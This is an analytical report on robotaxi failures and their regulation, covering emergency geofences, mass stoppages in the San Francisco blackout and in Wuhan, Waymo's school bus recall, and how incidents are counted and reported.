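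Other parts of the new rules address this more directly. Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car and follow instructions from emergency crews, and a 2024 state law provides for crews to move a car themselves or have it moved. A time limit for clearing the road would be stricter, but harder to meet safely, because a car surrounded by firefighters sometimes should stay still.

A phone line doesn't help when emergency responders have no time to call. The officers on Interstate 280 physically blocked the Waymo, and the highway patrol later said it had not been in touch with the company about the incident.

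### Emergency geofences

An emergency geofence is an electronic order for driverless fleets to leave or avoid an area. California's rules let emergency officials send one, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to comply. One message can keep a whole fleet away from a fire, so crews don't have to deal with the cars one by one.

During a two-minute delay, a car travelling at 25 mph covers about 0.8 miles, so one that was many blocks away when the message went out could still reach the scene. Someone also has to send the message, and the first officers to arrive have more urgent things to do. On Bush Street in May 2023, the Cruise car pulled up behind the battalion chief's vehicle two or three minutes after the chief had parked. A geofence would have kept the car away only if someone had sent the message almost at once.

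Geofences should work much better at long incidents, such as large fires, police standoffs and floods. They are poorly suited to moving ambulances, because the area to avoid keeps changing. Fire stations don't move, so a permanent rule against stopping in front of them could have prevented many of the station incidents in 2023, provided the cars had somewhere else to stop.

### The federal bill

In late July 2026 Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would extend similar rules to the whole country. According to Fischer, companies would have to set up a 24-hour hotline within 90 days of the bill becoming law and answer calls within 30 seconds. Officials could order cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. They would also have to send every emergency agency in their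 service areas a guide to their vehicles and update it within five days of any important change.

The bill would go further than California's rules by giving NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how driverless cars must support emergency crews, and by imposing civil penalties on companies that broke the rules. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief support the bill. In August, however, the Eno Center thought Congress was unlikely to pass federal standards for driverless passenger cars in the current session.

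California has a weaker form of enforcement. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of noncompliance", which the company must send to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer flags a clear danger of injury. The rules set no penalty for a notice, and the California State Assembly paper says it is unclear what the department would do with one. However, the department can limit how many cars a company operates, and where and when they operate.

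### Whether the remedies work

No published study appears to compare interference with emergency crews before and after any of these measures. The hotline rule has been in force for only five months, and a fair comparison would have to account for the growth in robotaxi traffic and the number of emergencies.

California's new reporting rules will provide some of the data. Companies must report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, how long it was there, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene. But they must do so only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. They would not have to report a car that blocks an ambulance for six minutes and then leaves by itself. It seems they also would not have to report one that gets going again after remote staff suggest a path.

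## One cause, many cars: the San Francisco blackout and the school bus fault

A fire crew can usually deal with one robotaxi in its way, even if it takes ten minutes. Dozens of cars stopping at once are much harder to deal with, because they overload the streets, the emergency services and the company's own staff at the same time. Robotaxis are more prone to such group failures than human drivers because the cars in a fleet have so much in common.

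### What the cars share

Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, as when seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on one day in May 2026. They also share a map, so an error in it can affect every car that passes. They all depend on mobile networks to reach the company's small group of remote staff, and they charge at the same few depots.

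Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that some of the robotaxis stuck in San Francisco's blackout of December 2025 were blocking others. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as a separate problem.

### How clustering changes the numbers

Suppose a fleet averages 100 stalls a year. If the stalls are independent, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is therefore the square root of 100, or 10, so nearly every year has between 70 and 130 stalls.

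Now suppose that the cars stall only in groups of k. To keep the same average, there must be 100/k groups a year. If the groups are independent of each other, the variance of their number is also 100/k. Each group adds k stalls, which multiplies the variance by k²:

variance of the yearly count = k² × (100/k) = 100 × k

The average is unchanged, but the variance is k times as large. With groups of 50, the standard deviation is about 71 stalls. About one year in seven has 200 or more stalls, and about one in seven has none, so a regulator who judged the fleet by a single year could conclude that the problem did not exist.

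Real fleets have both lone stalls and group stalls. If a fleet averages 100 lone stalls and one group of 100 a year, the variance in its yearly number of stalls is 100 + 100² = 10,100. The group accounts for half of the stalls but 99% of the variance.

Clustering also makes mileage a poor measure of experience. If a city has a major blackout once every ten years, a fleet of 1,000 cars there will drive ten times as many miles as a fleet of 100 but go through no more blackouts. The larger fleet will also have more cars on the road when one happens.

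For this kind of failure, it makes more sense to count years of service in each city. A company that had operated in five cities for two years without a mass stoppage would have ten city-years of service. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as three stoppages in ten city-years, or about one in each city every three years, however many miles the cars had driven.

### Cruise's group stoppages, 2022 and 2023

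Self-driving cars had stopped in groups in San Francisco well before the blackout. On 28 June 2022, 13 Cruise cars stopped near one junction on Gough Street, a main one-way road, and blocked several lanes, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Supplemental Comments & Updated Recommendations* (2023), a letter to NHTSA. Removing them by hand took hours. Cruise blamed the connection between the cars and its remote staff. The company told NHTSA in March 2023 that it had made improvements and had seen no clustering on a similar scale since. In May, the city recorded two incidents on consecutive days that each involved eight or more Cruise cars.

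Ten more Cruise cars stopped in the narrow streets of North Beach on 11 August 2023, the day after the state's vote for round-the-clock service. Cruise first said that crowds at a music festival more than four miles away had used up mobile bandwidth. Five days later it said that a pedestrian had deliberately touched one of the cars, causing it to make a fallback stop as if it had been in a crash. It said the bandwidth problem had affected other cars, near the festival. The city was not convinced, because a single touch did not obviously explain why cars had stopped on more than one street.

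The city's table lists 28 other incidents between September 2022 and June 2023 that involved more than one Cruise car, although the accompanying text gives the number as 21. Seventeen of the 28 involved only two cars.

Cruise told NHTSA that the Origin, a vehicle it was developing, could keep driving for a limited time without a network connection unless it needed help. The danger comes when many cars need help just as help becomes hard to reach. A disaster is likely to cause both. In the same letter, sent 28 months before the blackout, the city asked NHTSA to investigate how driverless cars would cope with power cuts, dark traffic lights and failed mobile networks.

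### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers of the utility PG&E, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Nearly a third of San Francisco lost electricity, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. A car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check out of caution early in its service and that the check had worked well in smaller outages.

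The best record of what happened comes from two filings with the state's utilities regulator, Waymo's (2026) and the city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The San Francisco Chronicle also obtained the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive, which appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The timeline below draws on all three sources.

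| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation, finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power; around this time, city dispatchers begin phoning the company |
| About 5 p.m. | The cars' requests to remote staff rise well above the usual level |
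| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send an ambulance to a call near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5:32 p.m. | The city tells driverless fleets to avoid the area around a fire near Grant Avenue |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers phone Waymo about a car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck there |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about the Grant Avenue car |
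| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service; dispatchers phone again about the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he has listed are clear |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. It isn't clear how the patient fared.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency line and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, and the fire department's calls were up by 58%. There were seven reports of Waymos blocking the city's public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

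### Counting the stoppages

Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 stoppage events, an average of nearly two per car. A stoppage event is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these events, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, which the city took to mean up to 64 cases, someone had to collect the car.

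Some accounts confuse the number of stoppages with the number of cars that stopped. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, but that is nearly twice as many as were in the area. It also reported at least 63 retrievals.

Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include ordinary waits, such as those behind another stationary vehicle, and stops caused by the blackout's traffic jams. The total therefore overstates how often dark signals left the cars stuck. It also excludes stops of under two minutes and doesn't show how long the others lasted. Duration matters because a car stopped at a junction for half an hour can close a street, while a two-minute stop is only a small nuisance.

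Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, presumably counting every crossing rather than each set of lights once. If all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, cars would have stalled at about 23% of those crossings at most. The true share must be lower, and it was probably small early in the afternoon and much higher after 5 p.m.

So the cars could generally handle a dark junction, and the main problem was that many of them sent requests for help at once. But the surge in requests doesn't explain why the car at the substation was in the way well before then, or why dispatchers were phoning from about 3 p.m., when Waymo says its cars were having no notable trouble with dark signals.

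Waymo's emergency line had also been slow before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the company without getting an effective response, until the mayor sent a text.

The city also disagrees with Waymo about how often emergency crews had to move cars. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city had records of at least four and thinks there were more, because its staff were busy with work more urgent than writing reports. The city identified only 42 separate incidents in total that day, a small fraction of the stoppages, for reasons the next section covers.

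### How a queue forms

Requests for remote assistance form a queue. Suppose cars send *a* requests per minute, each request takes *s* minutes to answer, and *c* people are on duty. Keeping up with the requests takes *a* × *s* people. If that is more than *c*, the queue grows by *a* − *c*/*s* requests every minute until requests slow down or more staff arrive.

Only some of these numbers are public. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one person for every 43 cars. The company has not published a staffing figure for December, when its fleet was about the same size. Nobody outside the company knows how often its cars ask for help. Seven American developers, including Waymo, refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat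 Operators*.

If all 7,000 crossings took place between noon and 6 p.m., they averaged about 19 a minute. Even if every crossing had led to a request that took a full minute to answer, 19 or 20 people could have kept up, so the average load was probably manageable. The backlog suggests that requests were bunched together, that they took much longer than a minute, that many had causes other than these crossings, or that few staff were free.

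A worked example with assumed figures shows how quickly bunching can cause trouble. Suppose 35 staff are free to help cars in the blackout and each request takes two minutes. Together they can answer 17.5 requests a minute.

| Period | Requests per minute | Staff needed | Cars waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 10 | 20 | Almost none |
| 20-minute surge | 25 | 50 | 150 |
| Next 20 minutes | 10 | 20 | Almost none |

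At the end of the surge, a car that sends a new request waits nearly nine minutes. The surge lasts 20 minutes but causes 40 minutes of delays.

In a real blackout, waiting cars can lengthen the queue of help requests. A car stuck at a junction blocks others, and some of those may then send requests too. The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car cannot drive to the next dark signal and send another request, but by then a large part of the fleet is standing still.

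The same surge can also disrupt the usual way of dealing with a stuck car, which is to call the company's emergency line. According to the SFCTA, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge of requests from its cars had delayed answers on that line. The team that coordinates with emergency crews, and can arrange for stuck cars to be moved, is part of Waymo's remote assistance operation.

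### What Waymo changed, and what it leaves open

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there treat dark signals as expected. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director of product management, told the hearing that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo's staff also now get an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Such an alert could have saved time in December, when nearly an hour passed between the surge and the decision to suspend service.

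This approach is sensible because cutting requests by three-quarters relieves the queue as much as hiring four times the staff, and it takes effect immediately. It removes a human check from junctions where other drivers are also confused, but Waymo's cars had mostly been handling those junctions correctly.

Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's centre for autonomy and robotics and used to advise NHTSA, has proposed a narrow remedy. She wants federal rules requiring companies to have backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Phil Koopman argues in the same article that, after the problems during the blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake might cut the power and the mobile network, fill the streets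 with debris and start fires, so cars would need help for many more reasons and it would be harder for them to contact remote staff.

In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The blackout remedy was never meant to address dead batteries. A car with a flat battery can't drive off when remote staff answer, so someone has to go and get it.

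San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and service area, and to require exercises with city agencies to test those plans. The city can't easily work out how many staff Waymo needs. At the March hearing, the company declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published the worldwide figures two weeks earlier. It also would not tell the city's supervisors how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would be able to respond faster.

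### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The largest documented mass stoppage outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road, according to a traffic police officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so about a tenth of them failed together.

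The police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating. A later article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which made them stop where they were as a fallback. It puts the number of cars at 80 to 100.

If that account is right, the cars in both Wuhan and San Francisco were able to drive but stood still because they were waiting for a remote connection or reply. Baidu's cars could not reach the company at all, whereas Waymo's cars could, but its staff were too busy to answer.

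Many of the Wuhan cars were on ring roads, where stopping in a traffic lane is far more dangerous than at a city junction. Several drivers could not avoid hitting the stationary cars from behind. The police reported no injuries. Some passengers were afraid to get out into fast traffic, and some waited nearly two hours on an elevated road. The emergency button and the phone in the back of the car brought no useful help, so the traffic police had to rescue them.

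Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day, and most of its cars there were still under covers in car parks 100 days later, according to 凤凰网. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to respond safely using its own computers when communication is unreliable or remote assistance fails. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China had begun authorising robotaxis again by 23 July, after a suspension of several months.

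The draft standard addresses the underlying problem more directly than adding remote staff would. A car that can at least leave the traffic lane by itself does less harm while it waits, whether because of a lost signal or a long queue. But the standard does not help when the shared fault is in the car's own software.

### How an update made cars pass school buses

Waymo's 2025 school bus fault was in the software and affected 3,067 driving systems. The cars made the same mistake one at a time, on different streets, over about two months.

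According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, a new prediction method in software released on 20 August 2025 triggered an older feature that keeps cars out of the way of priority vehicles, so cars stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on too early. Waymo has not explained what the software predicted in these cases. The software may have predicted that the bus would pull out.

The prediction method and the older feature each have a reasonable purpose, so a test of either one alone could easily have missed the fault. Testing every combination is a lot of work, because software with 50 such features has 1,225 pairs, and each pair may cause trouble in only a few kinds of scene.

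Most of the fleet did not get the new release until mid-September. The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The earlier weeks of limited use seem to have produced no known case, perhaps because the few cars with the new release met too few school buses.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the number of its cars passing stopped school buses and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix before its next regular update, and it updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way.

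Waymo knew of 12 citations (equivalent to traffic tickets) from the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. It reported no collisions. The cars already had the new software when Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December. The company filed the recall on 10 December.

Shared software spread the fault across the fleet, but also made it quick to repair. Waymo changed the behaviour of more than 3,000 cars in less than two weeks, which would be impossible with 3,000 human drivers. This speed is an advantage only if the company has identified the fault correctly.

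### Violations after the fix

The cars continued to pass school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place, but the district had recorded five more violations by 20 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but that can't explain the later ones. The district issued Waymo its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Four more violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

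In November the district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the problem was fixed, but Waymo refused. In early December the district provided seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed.

One explanation is that the update dealt with only one of several causes. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations between May 2025 and January 2026. The count starts three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Any violation before that release must have had another cause, but the individual dates are not public.

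The Austin violation of 12 January provides much clearer evidence of another cause. A Waymo with no passengers came towards a stopped school bus on a road with a 35 mph limit and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. These are preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

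The software fault in the recall does not seem to have contributed. The car had stopped correctly, but a person gave it the wrong answer, which caused the violation. In the blackout, the problem was that the cars waited too long for a human check that they mostly didn't need.

Senator Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. The concern is reasonable, because a car can reject advice that contradicts what it has detected, but is less able to do so when it requests help because its reading of the scene is uncertain. The office also questions whether the employee had an American driving licence, given that half of Waymo's remote staff are overseas. This employee was in Michigan, so distance and unfamiliar traffic laws are unlikely explanations.

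The NTSB is still investigating this and similar cases, and it has added another from 25 March 2026, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall remedy works. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. NHTSA has not said how many, and a growing fleet and closer attention from schools may have raised the number. Even so, these incidents are strong evidence that the update did not solve the whole problem.

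Waymo says it has made significant improvements since then and has had no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Whether a fleet counts as one driver

Waymo says it performs better around school buses than human drivers do, but that is a low standard. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Austin's school district issued more than 7,000 citations over about the same period that Waymo received 24.

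Waymo also says its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week across the country, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If so, they handle most of them correctly. But no published data show how many of those encounters were in Austin, or how many school buses the city's human drivers met, so it is impossible to compare the two rates.

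Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, compared repeat citations instead. About 98% of the drivers cited in the first semester did not receive another citation, while Waymo had 24 citations. He has a point, because a ticket seems to change how a person drives, but Waymo's cars will keep driving the same way until the company updates its software.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because one person meets far fewer school buses than a whole fleet does and so has fewer chances to reoffend. If the district had counted each Waymo car as a separate driver, many of the 24 violations might have been first offences. But treating the fleet as one driver makes more sense when the fault is in shared software, since any car running the same version is as likely to repeat the mistake as the car that got the ticket.

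## How these failures are reported and counted

Cameras on Austin's school buses record vehicles that pass them illegally, but no similar system records most other rare failures. The public usually learns about a stalled or misdirected robotaxi because someone happens to see it and report it.

### From the street to the dataset

Suppose a robotaxi stalls across a bus lane in San Francisco. Two neighbours call 311, the city's non-emergency line, and a third calls 911. The driver of a bus stuck behind the car radios the transit control centre, and a passer-by posts a video. That makes five accounts of one event, and perhaps none of the five people knows how long the car had been there.

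Staff at the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) collect such reports, remove duplicates and sort the rest by type, date and location. By 16 August 2023 they had processed 431 separate incidents involving driverless Cruise cars, up from 48 in the city's September 2022 filing, according to the city's letter to NHTSA (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). Callers to 911 had reported 28 of those 48, and the other 20 came from social media.

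It is hard to tell how much of this increase was real, because changes in how the city counted could have raised the total considerably on their own. The city's first term, "travel lane road failures", covered cars that stopped in the road for no apparent reason. The later term, "street interference incidents", also covers driving errors, such as failing to give way to a bus or a fire engine. The city had also begun to track reports from transit operators, firefighters and street maintenance crews.

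Most of the incidents were unexpected stops in bad places. Among those with a known location, over a quarter happened at a junction or on a crosswalk. More than 60% were on the "High Injury Network", the 12% of the city's street miles that account for 68% of severe and fatal injuries. But these streets tend to be busy and presumably have more robotaxis and more witnesses, so the locations of reported incidents don't show where a car was most likely to fail.

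Removing duplicates also requires deciding what counts as one incident. On 17 May 2023 a Cruise car drove into a work zone near Ocean Avenue and did not stop until a worker directing traffic stepped in front of it. It then circled the block and came back to the site twice. That could reasonably count as one incident or three. The city counts a group stoppage as one incident, even if it involves eight or more cars.

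*CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides for a state hearing on 7 August, puts the total for all companies at almost 600 incidents and calls this "likely a fraction of actual incidents".

### Why the city expected an undercount

An incident enters the record only if someone notices it, thinks it worth reporting and knows whom to call. Until August 2023 Cruise could charge for driverless rides only at night and in part of the city, so many of its cars' mistakes probably had few witnesses. The county's transport authority made a similar point in a January 2023 letter, quoted in the California State Assembly paper, and added that many people would not think to call 911 about a stopped car.

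According to the city, its staff every day met Cruise cars that did not follow directions from people controlling traffic. The city had no method of recording these encounters because the employees who saw the most, such as school crossing guards and parking control officers, would have constantly had to stop directing traffic to take notes.

Some quite serious near misses did not have to be reported. On 30 September 2022, a Cruise car entered a four-way junction after a light rail train with about 140 passengers had started to cross. The two did not collide, but the car blocked the train for seven minutes. A camera on the train recorded the incident, but no state or federal regulator required a report.

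People can also report software failures that did not happen. In 2023 activists immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A caller who mentioned the stalled car but not the cone would have added a false failure to the record. Such cases were probably too few to offset the undercount.

### The blackout as a test of coverage

Outsiders can rarely check how incomplete a city's record is, because only the company knows how often its cars stopped. The blackout of 20 December 2025 is an exception, because the city and Waymo both published a count.

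The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Waymo logged 1,593 stoppage events between noon and 11 p.m. The city assumed that as many as 64 of these ended with someone retrieving the car by hand.

| The city's 42 incidents as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| All 1,593 stoppage events | 2.6% |
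| The 64 or so manual retrievals | 66% |

The two counts measure different things, so they don't show that the city hears about one stop in 40, or about two-thirds of the serious ones.

Waymo's count and the city's overlap in time only from 2 to 11 p.m. Waymo counted only its own cars in the area that lost power, while the city's figure does not appear to be limited to that area or to one company. About a quarter of the city's incidents also involved several cars. If 11 of the 42 incidents had involved five cars each and the rest one, the reports would have covered 86 cars, and the 2.6% would become 5.4%.

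Waymo's total also includes ordinary waits in traffic that nobody would think to report. If half of the 1,593 stops were such waits, the city's share of the rest would double.

The 66% is even less reliable, because the 42 incidents are not a subset of the retrievals. A car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes and then drove off could have prompted several calls without needing a retrieval. Waymo's retrievals also include cars parked out of the way of traffic, which nobody had a reason to call about. Emergency crews documented moving a car in at least four of the city's incidents. For most of the others, the public record doesn't show how the car left.

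To calculate a real detection rate, someone would have to match the two lists by time and place. The city cannot do this because it has no access to Waymo's detailed records.

The city's figures allow a rough estimate of the total number of incidents that day. Of the 42 recorded incidents, 32 came from calls to 311, seven from calls to 911, three from fire department leaders and three from transit operators. These add up to 45, so some incidents must have been reported through more than one channel. Suppose three incidents were reported both to 311 and through one other channel. The other channels then received reports of 13 incidents, and 311 callers had also reported three of those, or 23%. If 311 callers reported the same share of all incidents that day, the true total was about 139 (32 × 13 ÷ 3).

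Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. The estimate is very uncertain because the overlap is only three incidents. It also assumes that a report through one channel doesn't make a report through another more likely. But a car blocking a main road probably prompts calls to several numbers, which would make 139 too low. Still, the calculation suggests that the city recorded perhaps a third, at most, of the incidents a witness might have thought worth reporting.

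Other details suggest an undercount. Waymos blocked transit vehicles in seven of the 42 incidents, but transit operators reported only three of the 42, so someone else reported at least four of the seven. Transit controllers said they knew of more cases that nobody had written up. The city also left out complaints that gave no specific location and many incidents that appeared only in the press or on social media.

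### What one incident can prove

A verified video of a car driving into floodwater proves that this can happen, at least with the software the car was running. It can also disprove a company's claim that it has solved a problem.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways in November 2026, citing two incidents that didn't involve a crash. One happened in closed freeway lanes, and the other where police were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Both came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

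Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company and the department could both be right, because the failures may have been rare per mile but still showed that the corrections did not work reliably. The department did not need a failure rate to decide that this was too dangerous for the road crews.

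A single incident can't show how often a failure happens, whether it is becoming more common or whether human drivers do better. Answering those questions requires knowing how many times cars encountered the same situation and what share of the failures were reported. That share depends heavily on publicity. If a fleet's mileage doubles, its failure rate per mile stays the same and news coverage doubles the share of failures that people report, the number of reports quadruples.

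Something like this may have happened in San Francisco in August 2023. In the first 16 days of the month, emergency responders reported more incidents with Cruise cars than in all of July, the previous monthly high. In the same period, state regulators held a hearing on the subject and voted to allow round-the-clock service. The rise could reflect more driving, worse driving or firefighters having more reason to report incidents.

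Videos also overrepresent dramatic failures, because people are more likely to share them. The clip of an officer swerving in front of a Waymo on Interstate 280 circulated widely before the DMV's ban became public. A car that waits for four minutes in an empty street at 3 a.m. will probably never appear in a video, even though the same mistake could later block an ambulance.

Even so, a list of verified incidents is useful as a minimum count. It can also show city officials where problems recur, as long as they remember that a street with no reported incidents may have had no witnesses.

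### Bus cameras, company logs, recalls and databases

Bus cameras avoid several of these biases. They don't depend on a passer-by's interest in robotaxis, and they record human drivers under the same rule. But they cover only one kind of failure, and a list of violations leaves out the times a car stopped correctly.

Company logs cover much more. Waymo can count every long stop in its fleet, and it found the school bus fault partly because its engineers investigated a rise in violations. But logs work best for events that the software recognises as unusual, so a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may record an uneventful drive. Logs can also miss effects on other people. After the blackout, for example, the city knew of more cases than Waymo did where emergency crews had moved the company's cars.

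Recall reports are often the best public source for failures without a crash, because they give dates, places and numbers. Waymo's June 2026 report on freeway construction zones described 13 entries into closed areas, most of which the public might otherwise never have heard about. However, a company files a report only after it decides there is a safety defect or the regulator insists. The company also writes the account, so failures that it considers acceptable or has not noticed are missing.

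Which events a public database of AI incidents counts depends on its rules for inclusion. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI and classifies each event as an incident or a hazard. Its single entry *Cruise Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Crashes and Regulatory Crackdown* covers both the car that sank into wet concrete and another Cruise car's collision with a fire truck, which injured a passenger. According to the AI-generated explanation, the entry is classified as an incident because of the injury.

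Someone who counted entries would therefore find one event instead of two, and someone who looked for failures without injuries could miss the wet-concrete incident. That incident might have qualified without the collision, since the monitor also tracks property damage. It is less clear whether the monitor would include a blocked lane that delayed people but damaged nothing. Databases like this are good for finding examples, but they reflect the biases of news coverage and are a poor basis for calculating rates.

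### California's new reports

Until 2026, California's main record of problems that didn't cause a crash was the disengagement report. Companies testing automated cars had to report each time the ADS shut off because of a failure or a test driver had to take over for safety. The California DMV announced the reports for the year to 30 November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Commercial service under a deployment permit was exempt, so the reports left out most of the automated driving the public would encounter.

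California's DMV dropped the requirement for disengagement reports in rules that took effect on 28 April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. This criticism is fair, because a company that told its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble would look worse than one that let its cars take risks.

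California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must file instead, apart from crash reports.

| Report | Who files it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | Companies with driverless cars: monthly in testing, quarterly in commercial service | A car stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely |
| Braking event | Companies testing cars, monthly | Braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more |
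| System failure | Mainly companies testing with a driver on board, monthly | A test driver taking over because of a malfunction |
| Miles driven | All companies, monthly or quarterly | The distance needed to calculate rates |
| Notice of noncompliance | Any company that receives one, within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | A traffic violation that a police officer saw |

The immobilisation report is the most relevant to rare failures. According to the Assembly paper, the DMV had previously learned of stuck cars only from social media and the news. Companies must now also state whether the car was on rail tracks, what they did to move it and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. Knowing whether several cars were stuck should make it easier to tell a group failure from a series of unrelated ones. The department can also combine these reports with the mileage reports to calculate how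 often cars get stuck per mile.

But the definition is narrow. At most about 64 (4%) of Waymo's 1,593 stops during the blackout would have counted, and probably fewer, because some of the retrieved cars were parked outside the traffic lanes. The state's position is now fairly close to that of Cruise, which in 2023 preferred to report only the stops that ended in a physical retrieval. San Francisco had objected that counting only these "would obscure as much as it reveals".

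The city had instead asked NHTSA for quarterly figures on any incident that affected a traffic lane for more than 30 seconds, to compare with the miles driven. It took the idea from its own buses and trains, whose reliability it measures by the average distance between failures.

The other reports also have gaps. Braking reports can reveal a car that brakes hard for a shadow, but not one that fails to brake for floodwater. The 35 mph threshold leaves out many city streets, and commercial fleets don't have to file these reports. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* does require a company to submit a year of braking and immobilisation data when it first applies to deploy driverless cars. The braking data therefore mostly help the department decide whether to let a new service start.

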